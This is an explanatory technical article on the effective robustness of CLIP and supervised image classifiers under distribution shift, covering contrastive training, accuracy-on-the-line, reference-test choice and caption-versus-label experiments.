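# Effective robustness of CLIP and supervised image classifiers as training data covers more visual domains

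## How CLIP and supervised classifiers learn, and how they are tested on unfamiliar images

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which OpenAI introduced in January 2021, trains a neural network to match images with their captions. A supervised classifier is the older kind of image-recognition network. It learns from images that people have sorted into a fixed list of classes, and it predicts one class for each new image. Both can recognise a dog in an ordinary photograph, but they can perform very differently on images unlike their training images, such as a pencil sketch or an embroidery of a dog.

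Researchers usually compare CLIP and supervised classifiers by effective robustness, which is how much more accurate a model is on unfamiliar images than baseline models with the same accuracy on familiar images. CLIP had a large lead on this measure in 2021, and researchers have been trying to explain it since. One possible explanation is the range of visual styles in CLIP's training data. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this in controlled experiments by adding clipart, sketches, paintings and other styles to the training data of both kinds of model. Both became more robust with more styles, and CLIP stayed ahead.

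### Learning from labels

A supervised classifier starts from a list of classes, say dog, cat and banana, and a collection of images that each carry one label from the list. For every image the network computes one score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The cross-entropy loss for the image is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the predicted probability of the correct class $y$. Suppose a photograph of a dog gets scores of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for banana. The probabilities are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If the correct label were banana, the same scores would give a loss of 2.41. Training changes the network's weights in small steps that reduce the average loss.

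A classifier can lower its loss by using any feature that predicts the label, even one that has little to do with the object. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of tortoises and sea turtles. The animals differ in their shells and feet, but people also tend to photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a network can do well by relying on the background. Fin-like feet are a core feature of the sea turtle because they identify the class in any setting. Blue water is a spurious feature, since it appears with sea turtles in the training data but doesn't help identify one on a beach.

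Every image in a class also has the same label. A wet dog, a sleeping dog and a cartoon dog are all labeled "dog", so the loss does not directly reward the network for representing the differences between them.

### Learning from captions

CLIP trains two networks together. The image encoder turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the text encoder turns a caption into a vector with the same number of entries. CLIP scales both vectors to length one, so their dot product measures how closely their directions match. The vectors lie in a shared space called the embedding space.

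For a batch of $N$ image-caption pairs, write $u_i$ for the vector of image $i$ and $v_j$ for the vector of caption $j$. The score of any image with any caption is $s_{ij} = u_i \cdot v_j / \tau$. Here $\tau$, the temperature, is a positive number that CLIP learns along with everything else; the smaller it is, the more a slight difference in similarity counts. The loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[ \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}} + \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}} \right]$$

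The first term is small when image $i$ scores much higher with its own caption than with the other captions in the batch. The second is small when caption $i$ scores much higher with its own image than with the other images. The loss is called "symmetric" because it makes the comparison in both directions, and "contrastive" because it compares correct pairs with incorrect ones.

Here is a batch of three pairs, with invented scores:

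| | "my dog on the beach" | "pencil sketch of a sleeping cat" | "bananas on a market stall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the dog | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sketch of the cat | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Photograph of the bananas | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The correct pairs lie on the diagonal. Softmax across each row gives the right caption a probability of 0.84 for the dog, 0.47 for the cat and 0.91 for the bananas. The losses are 0.17, 0.76 and 0.09, which average 0.34. Softmax down each column gives the right image a probability of 0.71, 0.67 and 0.91, for an average loss of 0.28. The loss for the batch is the mean of the two averages, about 0.31. A model that gave every combination the same score would have a loss of 1.10.

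Most of the remaining loss comes from the sketch, because it scores as high with the dog's caption as with its own. The next training step will mostly move the sketch's vector towards that of its own caption and away from that of the dog's caption.

Each half of this loss is a cross-entropy in which the captions (or images) in the batch serve as the classes, so the arithmetic of the two methods is similar. But CLIP's list of alternatives is new in every batch and contains whatever people wrote. The words "pencil sketch" and "sleeping" can help to separate the cat's caption from the others, just as "cat" can.

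Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI used this procedure at a very different scale in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, training CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in batches of 32,768.

### Classifying without labelled examples

A trained CLIP model has no built-in list of classes. To use it as a classifier, a user writes a short description of each class, passes the descriptions through the text encoder, and assigns each image to the class whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, gives the example of classifying photos of dogs and cats with the descriptions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat". This is called zero-shot classification because the model trains on zero labelled examples from the task.

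The wording of the text prompts affects CLIP's accuracy. On ImageNet, the standard benchmark for image classification, Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points by putting the class name into "a photo of a ..." instead of using the bare name. They gained a further 3.5 points by writing 80 such prompts for each class, including "a photo of a big ..." and "a photo of a small ...", and averaging their text vectors into one.

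The result has the same form as the last layer of a supervised classifier, with one vector per class that the model compares with the image's features. Zero-shot CLIP gets these vectors from text, whereas a supervised classifier learns them from labelled images.

### Distribution shift and visual domains

Machine-learning researchers usually test a model on images from the same source as its training images. A distribution shift occurs when the test images come from a different source. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, define the distribution gap as the difference between a model's error rates on the original and new distributions of labeled images. Each error rate is the probability that the model mislabels a random image from that distribution. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on images from the reference source, often ImageNet,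 and out-of-distribution accuracy is accuracy on images from a different source or style.

Kempf and colleagues use "domain" to mean a group of images that share a style, such as photographs, sketches or paintings. A distribution shift can also occur within a single domain, for example from photographs of upright chairs to photographs of chairs lying on their sides.

The literature uses the word "natural" in two ways. Natural images are roughly photographs. A natural distribution shift arises in real images, whereas researchers create a synthetic shift by using a computer to add noise or blur to existing test images. A set of hand-drawn sketches is therefore a natural distribution shift, even though the sketches are not natural images.

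### The test sets

Most of the evidence about CLIP's robustness rests on a handful of image collections.

- ImageNet is the usual reference. Its standard version has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million labelled training images, and its annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc."
- ImageNetV2 is an attempt to make the ImageNet test again. Recht and colleagues repeated the original collection process, down to the photo-sharing site Flickr and the period of upload, and obtained 10,000 new images. Existing models still lost roughly 11 to 14 points of accuracy.
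- ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, origami, tattoos and toys. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, built it and found that a ResNet-50, a common supervised classifier, mislabelled 63.9% of its images, against 7.9% of the ImageNet images from the same 200 classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang and colleagues, consists of sketch-like images and matches ImageNet's own test set in classes and size.
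- ObjectNet shows everyday objects against random backgrounds, from unusual viewpoints and in unusual rotations.
- ImageNet-A contains real, unedited images that its makers kept because a ResNet-50 got them wrong.
- DomainNet contains about 0.6 million images in 345 classes, with every class present in six domains: clipart, infograph (infographics that feature the object), painting, quickdraw, real (mostly photographs) and sketch.

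Peng, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Moment Matching for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, built DomainNet by searching the web for each class name together with a domain name, as in "aeroplane painting", and keeping only the images that two annotators both accepted. The exception is the quickdraw images, which are doodles by players of an online drawing game, 500 for each class. Because every style includes the same classes and enough images for training, a researcher can choose which styles a model learns from. The ImageNet variants, by contrast, are used mainly for testing. Only two of them, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, move clearly away from photographs, so if the variety of styles in the training data matters, it should matter most on those two.

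### The 2021 result

Before CLIP, models improved on these tests mostly by improving on ImageNet. In 2020, Taori and colleagues showed that a model's ImageNet accuracy predicted its accuracy under natural shifts fairly well, and that few techniques raised a model above this trend. Radford and colleagues then tested zero-shot CLIP on the same seven test sets: the five ImageNet relatives above and two sets of video frames.

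To show the difference they picked two models with the same ImageNet accuracy, their best CLIP model and a supervised ResNet-101, and compared the two elsewhere:

| Test set | ResNet-101 (%) | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3 | 70.1 | +5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7 | 88.9 | +51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6 | 72.3 | +39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2 | 60.2 | +35.0 |
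| ImageNet-A | 2.7 | 77.1 | +74.4 |

Across the seven sets, zero-shot CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under shift.

Some of these rows are stronger evidence than others. The ImageNet-A row probably overstates CLIP's advantage, since the set consists of images that a close relative of the ResNet-101 misclassified. ImageNet-R has 200 classes and ImageNet has 1,000, so CLIP's 88.9% on ImageNet-R does not mean that it classifies cartoons more easily than photographs. CLIP's lead on ImageNetV2, the set most like ImageNet, is small. But its leads of 35 points on sketches and 40 on oddly placed objects are hard to dismiss, and no earlier model had achieved anything close to them.

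Some test images may also have been in CLIP's training data. Radford and colleagues searched that data for near-duplicates and measured how much these affected the scores. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) cautions that outsiders cannot verify this check because OpenAI never released the data.

The basic finding has held up on natural shifts. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) again found OpenAI's zero-shot models well above the baseline trend, on average, across the same five ImageNet-related test sets. But CLIP's advantage doesn't extend to every kind of robustness. In *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024), CLIP has a similar lead on natural shifts but generally no lead over standard classifiers on the benchmark's other tests.

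### Why the cause was unclear

Radford and colleagues suggested that CLIP might be more robust because a zero-shot model has not trained on ImageNet and so should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only there. OpenAI's announcement compared ordinary classifiers to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. But Radford and colleagues said that CLIP's large and diverse data or its use of language could equally be responsible. They also attributed the gain on ImageNet-R to the creative content in CLIP's training data, an explanation based on the images CLIP trained on rather than on its lack of ImageNet training.

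The trouble is that the two models in the table had almost nothing in common except their ImageNet score:

| | Supervised ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | ImageNet, almost all photographs | Images from across the internet, in many styles |
| Number of images | About 1.28 million | 400 million |
| What comes with each image | One of 1,000 labels | A free-text caption |
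| Loss | Cross-entropy over a fixed list | Symmetric contrastive loss over the batch |
| How it represents classes at test time | Output layer learned from labelled images | Averaged text prompts |
| Training on ImageNet's labelled set | Yes | No |
| Network | Convolutional network | Vision transformer |

Radford and colleagues found that CLIP models of different designs and sizes were about equally robust, which made the last row an unlikely explanation. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) set out to test the five remaining explanations one at a time: the amount of data, the choice of images, the captions, the prompts and the loss.

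Two of the five, the caption supervision and the variety of the training images, are especially hard to separate. Labelling is slow and expensive (ImageNet's full collection of 14 million images took more than 25,000 workers), whereas the web already has captions for images of all kinds. Fang and colleagues point out that captions therefore made it practical to train on such a varied collection. Captions could help a model because of what it learns from them about each image, or only because they make more kinds of image available for training. Comparing CLIP with an ImageNet classifier can't separate these explanations. That requires experiments that change either the supervision or the images while holding the other fixed.

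## How effective robustness is calculated, and how the choice of reference test changes the answer

The 2021 comparison between CLIP and the ResNet-101 was easy to interpret because both models had the same ImageNet accuracy, but most pairs of models don't. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on a shifted test, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points under the shift and the first loses only 5. To decide which is more robust, we need to know how much accuracy a model normally keeps under this shift, given its standard accuracy. Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness to take this into account.

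### Accuracy on the line

Taori and colleagues collected 204 ImageNet models and plotted each model's accuracy on a shifted test against its accuracy on ImageNet. The 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness, fell close to a straight line. $R^2$, the share of the variation between models that the line accounts for, was 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet.

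The points form a straight line only after a rescaling of both axes. Taori and colleagues used the logit,

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln \frac{p}{1-p},$$

which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. A model that improves from 50% to 60% moves up by 0.41 on the logit scale. From 90%, a move of the same size ends at 93.1%. This makes sense for accuracy, which cannot rise above 100% however good the model gets.

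In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern much more widely, using over 3,000 trained models and the probit, a function similar to the logit. Researchers now call the pattern by the paper's title. $R^2$ was 0.996 across 219 models for the shift from ImageNet to ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for a shift from older to newer satellite images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, even old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks.

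### From the line to a score

Let $x$ be a model's in-distribution accuracy. The line gives a predicted out-of-distribution accuracy

$$\beta(x) = \text{expit}(w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b),$$

where expit is the inverse of the logit, and $w$ and $b$ are the slope and intercept that best fit the baseline models. Effective robustness is the actual accuracy minus the prediction:

$$\rho = \text{acc}_{\text{ood}} - \text{expit}(w \cdot \text{logit}(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}) + b).$$

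Here is an invented example with $w = 0.9$ and $b = -0.8$:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 60% | 75% |
| Its logit | 0.405 | 1.099 |
| 0.9 × logit − 0.8 | −0.435 | 0.189 |
| Predicted out-of-distribution accuracy | 39.3% | 54.7% |
| Actual out-of-distribution accuracy | 50% | 55% |
| Effective robustness (points) | +10.7 | +0.3 |

Model A has much higher effective robustness, but model B is more accurate on both tests, so B is the better choice for anyone who needs a model today. Model A is still of interest because it would reach 65.4% under the shift if its makers could raise its in-distribution accuracy to 75% and keep its 10.7 points of effective robustness, though there is no guarantee that they could.

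Because high effective robustness can be useless in practice, Taori and colleagues proposed a second measure, relative robustness, which is the change in out-of-distribution accuracy that a technique causes in a given model. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to fool it, shows why both measures are necessary. On one set of video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but adversarial training made ResNet-50 models an average of 8.5 points less accurate on the shifted frames.

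If two models have the same in-distribution accuracy, the line predicts the same out-of-distribution accuracy for both, so their effective robustness differs by as much as their actual out-of-distribution accuracy. CLIP's 35-point lead over the ResNet-101 on ImageNet-Sketch is therefore also a 35-point lead in effective robustness when ImageNet is the reference test.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

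Taori and colleagues tested whether more training images alone make a model more robust by training on as little as 1/32 of ImageNet. The models trained on less data were less accurate on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2 but stayed on the line, so their effective robustness did not change. Cutting the number of classes had the same effect. Miller and colleagues got the same result with random samples of 1% to 80% of CIFAR-10. They also found that models stay on the line throughout training, with an $R^2$ of 0.99.

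Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why this happens. Suppose there are two classes, and the images of each form a round cloud of points in a space with $d$ dimensions. The clouds have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same spread $\sigma$. A linear classifier separates them with a flat boundary at right angles to some direction $\theta$. Its in-distribution accuracy is

$$\text{acc}_{\text{id}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\theta \cdot \mu}{\sigma \lVert\theta\rVert}\right),$$

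where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The fraction measures how far each centre lies from the boundary, in units of the spread.

Now let the distribution shift. The centre $\mu$ becomes $a\mu + c\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length one, and the spread becomes $g\sigma$. Putting the new values into the same formula, and undoing $\Phi$ on both sides, gives

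$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ood}}) = \frac{a}{g}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{id}}) + \frac{c}{g\sigma} \cdot \frac{\theta \cdot \Delta}{\lVert\theta\rVert}.$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit, so the first term gives a straight line on the probit scale. The last term depends on the angle between the classifier's direction and the direction of the shift. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one. With 100,000 dimensions, the last fraction is typically about 0.003. Classifiers whose directions are independent of $\Delta$ therefore lie close to one line, regardless of their accuracy.

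More data from the original distribution brings $\theta$ closer to $\mu$ and moves the classifier up the line. It can't turn $\theta$ towards $\Delta$, because the data contain no information about $\Delta$, but data from another source might do so. Miller and colleagues make this point about pretraining, and it also applies to visual domains. If the shift is from photographs to sketches, a training set with some sketches in it could lift a model above the line.

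This is a toy model, and Miller and colleagues do not offer it as a description of real images. But it fits a puzzling finding by Taori and colleagues that extra data from outside ImageNet sometimes helped a great deal and sometimes not at all. One model trained on extra data had 29.1 points of effective robustness on ImageNet-R, while a ResNet-101 trained on Google's collection of 300 million images had −0.23 points on a milder shift.

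### When there is no reliable line

Effective robustness is reliable only when a straight line fits the relationship between models' accuracies on the two tests, and for some shifts, such as ImageNet-A, no line does. Because of how ImageNet-A's makers selected the images, models less accurate than a ResNet-50 do little better than chance on it. For more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. This bend is another reason to discount CLIP's 74-point lead on ImageNet-A.

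Miller and colleagues found worse cases. They trained models to detect tumours in tissue samples and tested them on samples from a new hospital, where models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from 50% (chance) to 95%. Adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 test images also weakened the correlation ($R^2$ = 0.44), although it was much stronger (0.93) when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data together with nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation negative.

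Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that even when the line appears to fit well, a positive trend over a whole test set can hide groups of images with the opposite trend. In one case, they trained 2,804 models on photographs, paintings and cartoons of seven classes, and tested them on 3,929 sketches. In-distribution accuracy and accuracy on all the sketches had a correlation of 0.81. They then searched for the subset of sketches with the lowest correlation, and found about 250 on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse. When the subset had to contain 60% of the sketches, the correlation was about zero.

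A search for an unfavourable subset will usually find something, so the result needs controls. Salaudeen and colleagues confirmed the trends on models that were not used in the search. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and subsets of the hardest images had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal. The reversed group is only about 6% of the test set for sketches, which makes this a modest qualification there, but it was over 70% for chest X-rays. An effective robustness score is an average, so a model can have a positive score while doing worse than expected on a sizeable group of images.

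By contrast, the accuracies of zero-shot vision-language models such as CLIP stayed positively correlated on the selected subsets, with a correlation of 0.78 for the sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues warn against taking this as a sign of robustness. These models had not specifically trained on the "in-distribution" images, so both tests may have been unfamiliar to them, or both may have been familiar, since the datasets are public. It is therefore unclear what "in-distribution" means for a model like CLIP, and the calculation of its effective robustness depends on that definition.

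### What happens with a different reference test

Almost all early work on CLIP used ImageNet as the reference test, although the classifiers had trained on ImageNet's labelled images and CLIP had not. To see why this matters, suppose model B from the example above had trained on some other dataset and therefore scored only 60% on the reference test, but still scored 55% on the shifted test. The line would predict 39.3%, and the model's effective robustness would rise from 0.3 to 15.7 points even though it was no better at the shifted test.

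*Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) shows that this is a practical problem. The paper compares 36 models trained on ImageNet with 13 CLIP models trained on YFCC-15M, a set of about 15 million captioned images. The ImageNet group includes ordinary classifiers and CLIP models trained with template captions ("A photo of a ..."). The shifted test is ImageNetV2.

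With ImageNet as the reference test, the line for the YFCC models was above the line for the ImageNet models at all but the lowest accuracies. Shi and colleagues then built a second reference test from YFCC images, and with that test the ImageNet models' line was mostly higher. The models and their ImageNetV2 scores were the same in both comparisons, but each group looked more robust when the reference test came from the other group's training data.

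The remedy that Shi and colleagues propose is to use both reference tests at once. If $x$ is a model's accuracy on one and $y$ its accuracy on the other, the prediction becomes

$$\beta(x, y) = \text{expit}(w_x \cdot \text{logit}(x) + w_y \cdot \text{logit}(y) + b).$$

On the logit scale, this is a plane instead of a line. Effective robustness is still the actual accuracy minus the predicted accuracy. To fit the plane, Shi and colleagues trained models on each dataset separately and on mixtures of the two, so that the models had many combinations of $x$ and $y$.

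They needed labelled test images from datasets that have captions but no labels. For YFCC they searched the image tags for ImageNet class names, and for LAION, a collection of image-text pairs scraped from the web, they searched the whole caption. They kept only images that matched exactly one class, and held out 50 images from every class with at least 100. This gave 451 classes for YFCC and 408 for LAION. Nobody checked the labels by hand, so some are presumably wrong.

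For the comparison with LAION, they trained CLIP on up to 15 million LAION images. The change of measure made a large difference:

| Shifted test | $R^2$, ImageNet reference only | $R^2$, both references | LAION models' effective robustness, ImageNet reference only | LAION models' effective robustness, both references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.992 | 0.999 | +1.42 | −0.03 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.216 | 0.982 | +9.48 | −0.65 |
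| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.281 | 0.937 | +8.71 | −1.10 |
| ObjectNet | 0.849 | 0.906 | +4.24 | +1.77 |
| Average | | | +5.96 | 0.00 |

The average for the YFCC models fell from 2.59 to 0.77 points. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models do not have better effective robustness than standard image classifiers.

The single-reference figures in the table are smaller than those from 2021 partly because of how Shi and colleagues fitted their baseline. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs only to standard ImageNet models. Shi and colleagues fitted theirs to all of their models, including the CLIP models, so the baseline runs between the two groups and the ImageNet models average −5.05. The gap between the groups is therefore about 11 points with one reference test, and it almost disappears with two.

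Perhaps the best evidence from Shi and colleagues is a comparison that gets less attention. They compared classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with classifiers trained on ImageNet, using new test sets in the style of CIFAR-10. On one of these sets, the ImageNet models had 3.91 points of effective robustness with CIFAR-10 as the only reference, but 0.56 with both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as references. Both groups learned from labels, so a mismatch between the training data and the reference test can evidently produce several points of apparent robustness without captions.

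### The exceptions

Shi and colleagues also scored models that they had not used to fit the plane, including some downloaded from other groups, and not all of them ended up near zero. OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on about 400 million LAION image-text pairs, had an effective robustness of 39.8 points on ImageNet-R with ImageNet as the only reference and 7.5 points with both references. On ImageNet-Sketch, adding the second reference lowered its effective robustness from 38.9 points to −1.3. Its average across four tests with both references was 1.3 points.

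It is unclear whether the 7.5 points are real robustness that neither reference test accounts for or an error in the plane's predictions. The plane was fitted to models trained on far less data, and OpenCLIP's accuracies probably lie outside the range those models covered, where a small error in the plane's slope would matter more.

Two other groups of models kept a larger average advantage. SLIP, which combines CLIP's training with an image-only task, averaged 3.2 points. WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a CLIP model before and after further training on ImageNet, averaged 4.7 points when the original model came from LAION, and 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about either group, because it is unclear what counts as a model's training distribution when its makers have altered its images or weights.

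### Does the second reference test remove the effect of diversity?

LAION contains sketches, which is a serious problem for using a LAION reference test to study visual domains. It weakens Shi and colleagues' assumption that ImageNet and LAION images are fairly similar to each other compared with the sketches in ImageNet-Sketch. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 14% of a de-duplicated version of LAION consists of renditions such as drawings and paintings, against about 1% of ImageNet. A test set drawn from LAION will probably contain a fair number of renditions too, although matching captions to class names could have changed the share.

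Suppose two hypothetical models both classify 60% of photographs correctly. The first was trained on drawings and gets 50% of them right, while the second was not and gets 20%. On a reference test of 86% photographs and 14% drawings, the first scores 58.6% and the second 54.4%, a difference due entirely to the drawings. If these scores are then used to predict accuracy on sketches, the first model's predicted accuracy will be higher, so some of its gain from more diverse training will no longer count as effective robustness.

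The plane can also remove the effect less directly. ImageNet models do relatively well on the ImageNet test and LAION models on the LAION test, so the two scores together strongly indicate which data a model was trained on. The regression can then predict higher accuracy on sketches for LAION models, whether that accuracy comes from drawings in the training set, captions or something else about LAION. The $R^2$ of 0.982 on ImageNet-R means that the two reference scores predict the third score very well, but it doesn't explain why LAION models are good at renditions.

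The table partly supports this objection. Adding the LAION test improved the predictions most on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, the two tests made up of renditions. But the single line also fitted worst on these tests, so its predictions had the most room to improve. Removing the renditions from the LAION reference test and refitting the plane would check the objection directly, but Shi and colleagues did not do this. They do acknowledge that the "out-of-distribution" tests may no longer be out of distribution for models trained on web-scale data.

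The objection does not justify using a single reference test. Drawings in the training data probably do not explain the reversal on ImageNetV2, a test modelled on ImageNet's photographs, or the CIFAR-10 result. On shifts between similar kinds of photograph, much of CLIP's apparent lead seems to come from using ImageNet as the reference. On sketches and other renditions, the two-test score measures only whether a model does better than expected from its accuracy on its own training distribution, including the drawings in it. Because the score controls for the drawings, it is the wrong measure for finding out whether they helped.

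A simpler solution is to compare models trained on the same images, so that none has a special advantage on the reference test. Shi and colleagues do not intend their measure to replace the single-reference version in that situation, and the two measures can rank models quite differently. Among the LAION models, their rankings on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of −0.49. Kempf and colleagues take the simpler approach by training CLIP and the supervised classifiers on similar mixtures of images. They plot accuracy at successive stages of training, averaging each point over three epochs (passes through the training data) and three training runs, and compare the resulting trends.

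## Captions against labels on the same photographs

Comparing captions with labels on the same images requires a dataset that has both. Web collections such as YFCC have text but no labels. ImageNet has reliable labels but no text, so Fang and colleagues recovered the original captions of ImageNet photographs. Their caption-trained models were no more robust than their label-trained ones, and they concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from which images it was trained on. Later experiments with labels extracted automatically from captions also produced robust classifiers, but whether these beat CLIP depends on the source of the images, the amount of data and the classes tested.

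### Recovering ImageNet's captions

Much of ImageNet came from Flickr, where people give their photographs titles, descriptions and tags. A 2011 release of ImageNet included the web address of every image, so Fang and colleagues could look up the text. They began with 14.2 million addresses and kept the Flickr images in the 1,000 standard classes, which left 642,147. They then removed images not in the standard training set and captions that contained profanity. The result, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 photographs, each with a human-checked label and the text its owner wrote.

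The text is typical of the web. A photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night", and one of a drake is titled "Reflected Duck". The median caption is 17 words long. The class name appears in only 52% of the titles, but in 94% of cases it appears somewhere in the title, description or tags.

Fang and colleagues trained CLIP on these captions and a supervised classifier on the labels, with the same ResNet-50 image encoder in both. They also trained on subsets of the data, which makes it possible to compare models of similar ImageNet accuracy:

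| Training (accuracy in %) | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, all images, Flickr text | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Classifier, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Classifier, 40% of the images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Classifier, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| CLIP, all images, template captions | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

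On ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R, CLIP trained with Flickr text falls between the classifiers trained on 30% and 40% of the images. It is slightly worse than both on sketches and slightly better than both on ObjectNet. If captions were the source of the large lead that OpenAI reported for CLIP in 2021, some of that lead should appear here, but CLIP's only lead over both classifiers is a point or two on ObjectNet.

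Template captions, which give only the class name in a fixed phrase, raised ImageNet accuracy by 19 points over the Flickr text, so at this scale the extra words in the Flickr text seem to have mostly hurt training. But the template captions did not improve robustness. The template model beat the full classifier by about 2 points on ImageNet but trailed it by 4 on ImageNet-R and 3 on sketches.

### The text encoder, the prompts and the loss

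Half a million captions may have been too few for CLIP's text encoder to learn enough language to help. Fang and colleagues tested this by starting from OpenAI's text encoder, already trained on 400 million image-text pairs. ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 35.6%, and to 38.3% when they kept the text encoder's weights fixed. Accuracy under shift rose about as much as expected from the trend. The model with the fixed text encoder scored 15.5% on ImageNet-R and 5.0% on sketches, while a classifier with 41.2% accuracy on ImageNet scored 16.7% and 7.2%.

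They also tested whether the prompts used at test time could explain CLIP's robustness. In more than a hundred experiments on a trained CLIP model, they varied the phrases, the class names, and the number of phrases and synonyms, and surrounded the class name with random words. Some prompts raised effective robustness, but only by making the model less accurate, and random guessing has the same effect.

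Random guessing can raise a model's effective robustness even though it lowers accuracy both in distribution and under shift. Take the invented baseline from the previous section, with a slope of 0.9 and an intercept of −0.8. A model exactly on this line with 75% in-distribution accuracy has 54.7% accuracy under shift. If it guesses at random among a thousand classes on half of all images, its accuracies fall to about 37.5% and 27.4%. The line predicts only 22.1% under shift for a model with 37.5% in-distribution accuracy, so the guessing model has about 5 points of effective robustness.

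The remaining factor is the contrastive loss, which researchers also use without text. SimCLR, for example, crops and recolours each image to make two altered copies, then trains a network to match them among copies of other images. Fang and colleagues tested several such methods on ImageNet images and found little or no effective robustness. An image-only method of a different kind, which hides parts of an image and trains a network to fill them in, did somewhat better, for reasons they could not identify, but was still far less robust than CLIP.

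### A classifier that nearly matches CLIP on YFCC

These experiments show that captions do not make ImageNet training more robust. Fang and colleagues then used YFCC-15M to test whether a model can have CLIP's robustness without captions. CLIP models trained on this dataset do perform above the ImageNet trend.

Each of the dataset's 14.8 million images received a label if its title and description together matched the name of exactly one ImageNet class. The rest were discarded. This left 1.69 million images, or 11.4% of the data, spread very unevenly over 953 classes. One class had a single image and another had 280,351.

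They then took a network that another group had trained with SimCLR on all the YFCC images, without their captions, and trained it further as a classifier on the 1.69 million labelled ones. The comparison is with a CLIP model of the same design trained on all the images and captions:

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then classification | 35.7 | 18.8 |

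Each model's accuracy under distribution shift is about 53% of its ImageNet accuracy. Fang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness and that every other factor contributes little or nothing. They think captions help only indirectly, by making it practical to build varied training sets.

The YFCC result is good evidence that a model does not need a text encoder to reach this level of robustness. It is weaker evidence that labels are as good as captions, because most of the classifier's ability came from SimCLR. Without SimCLR, 20 epochs of training on the text-matched labels gave 5.7% accuracy on ImageNet. The CLIP model had no image-only training, so the two models differ in more than whether they learned from labels or captions. The labels also came from the captions, although the classifier used only the class names that appeared there.

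YFCC's advantage over ImageNet is also open to doubt, since most of it disappeared when Shi and colleagues added a second reference test. This does not affect the comparison between captions and labels on the same images, but it weakens the evidence that CLIP's robustness comes from its training images rather than its captions.

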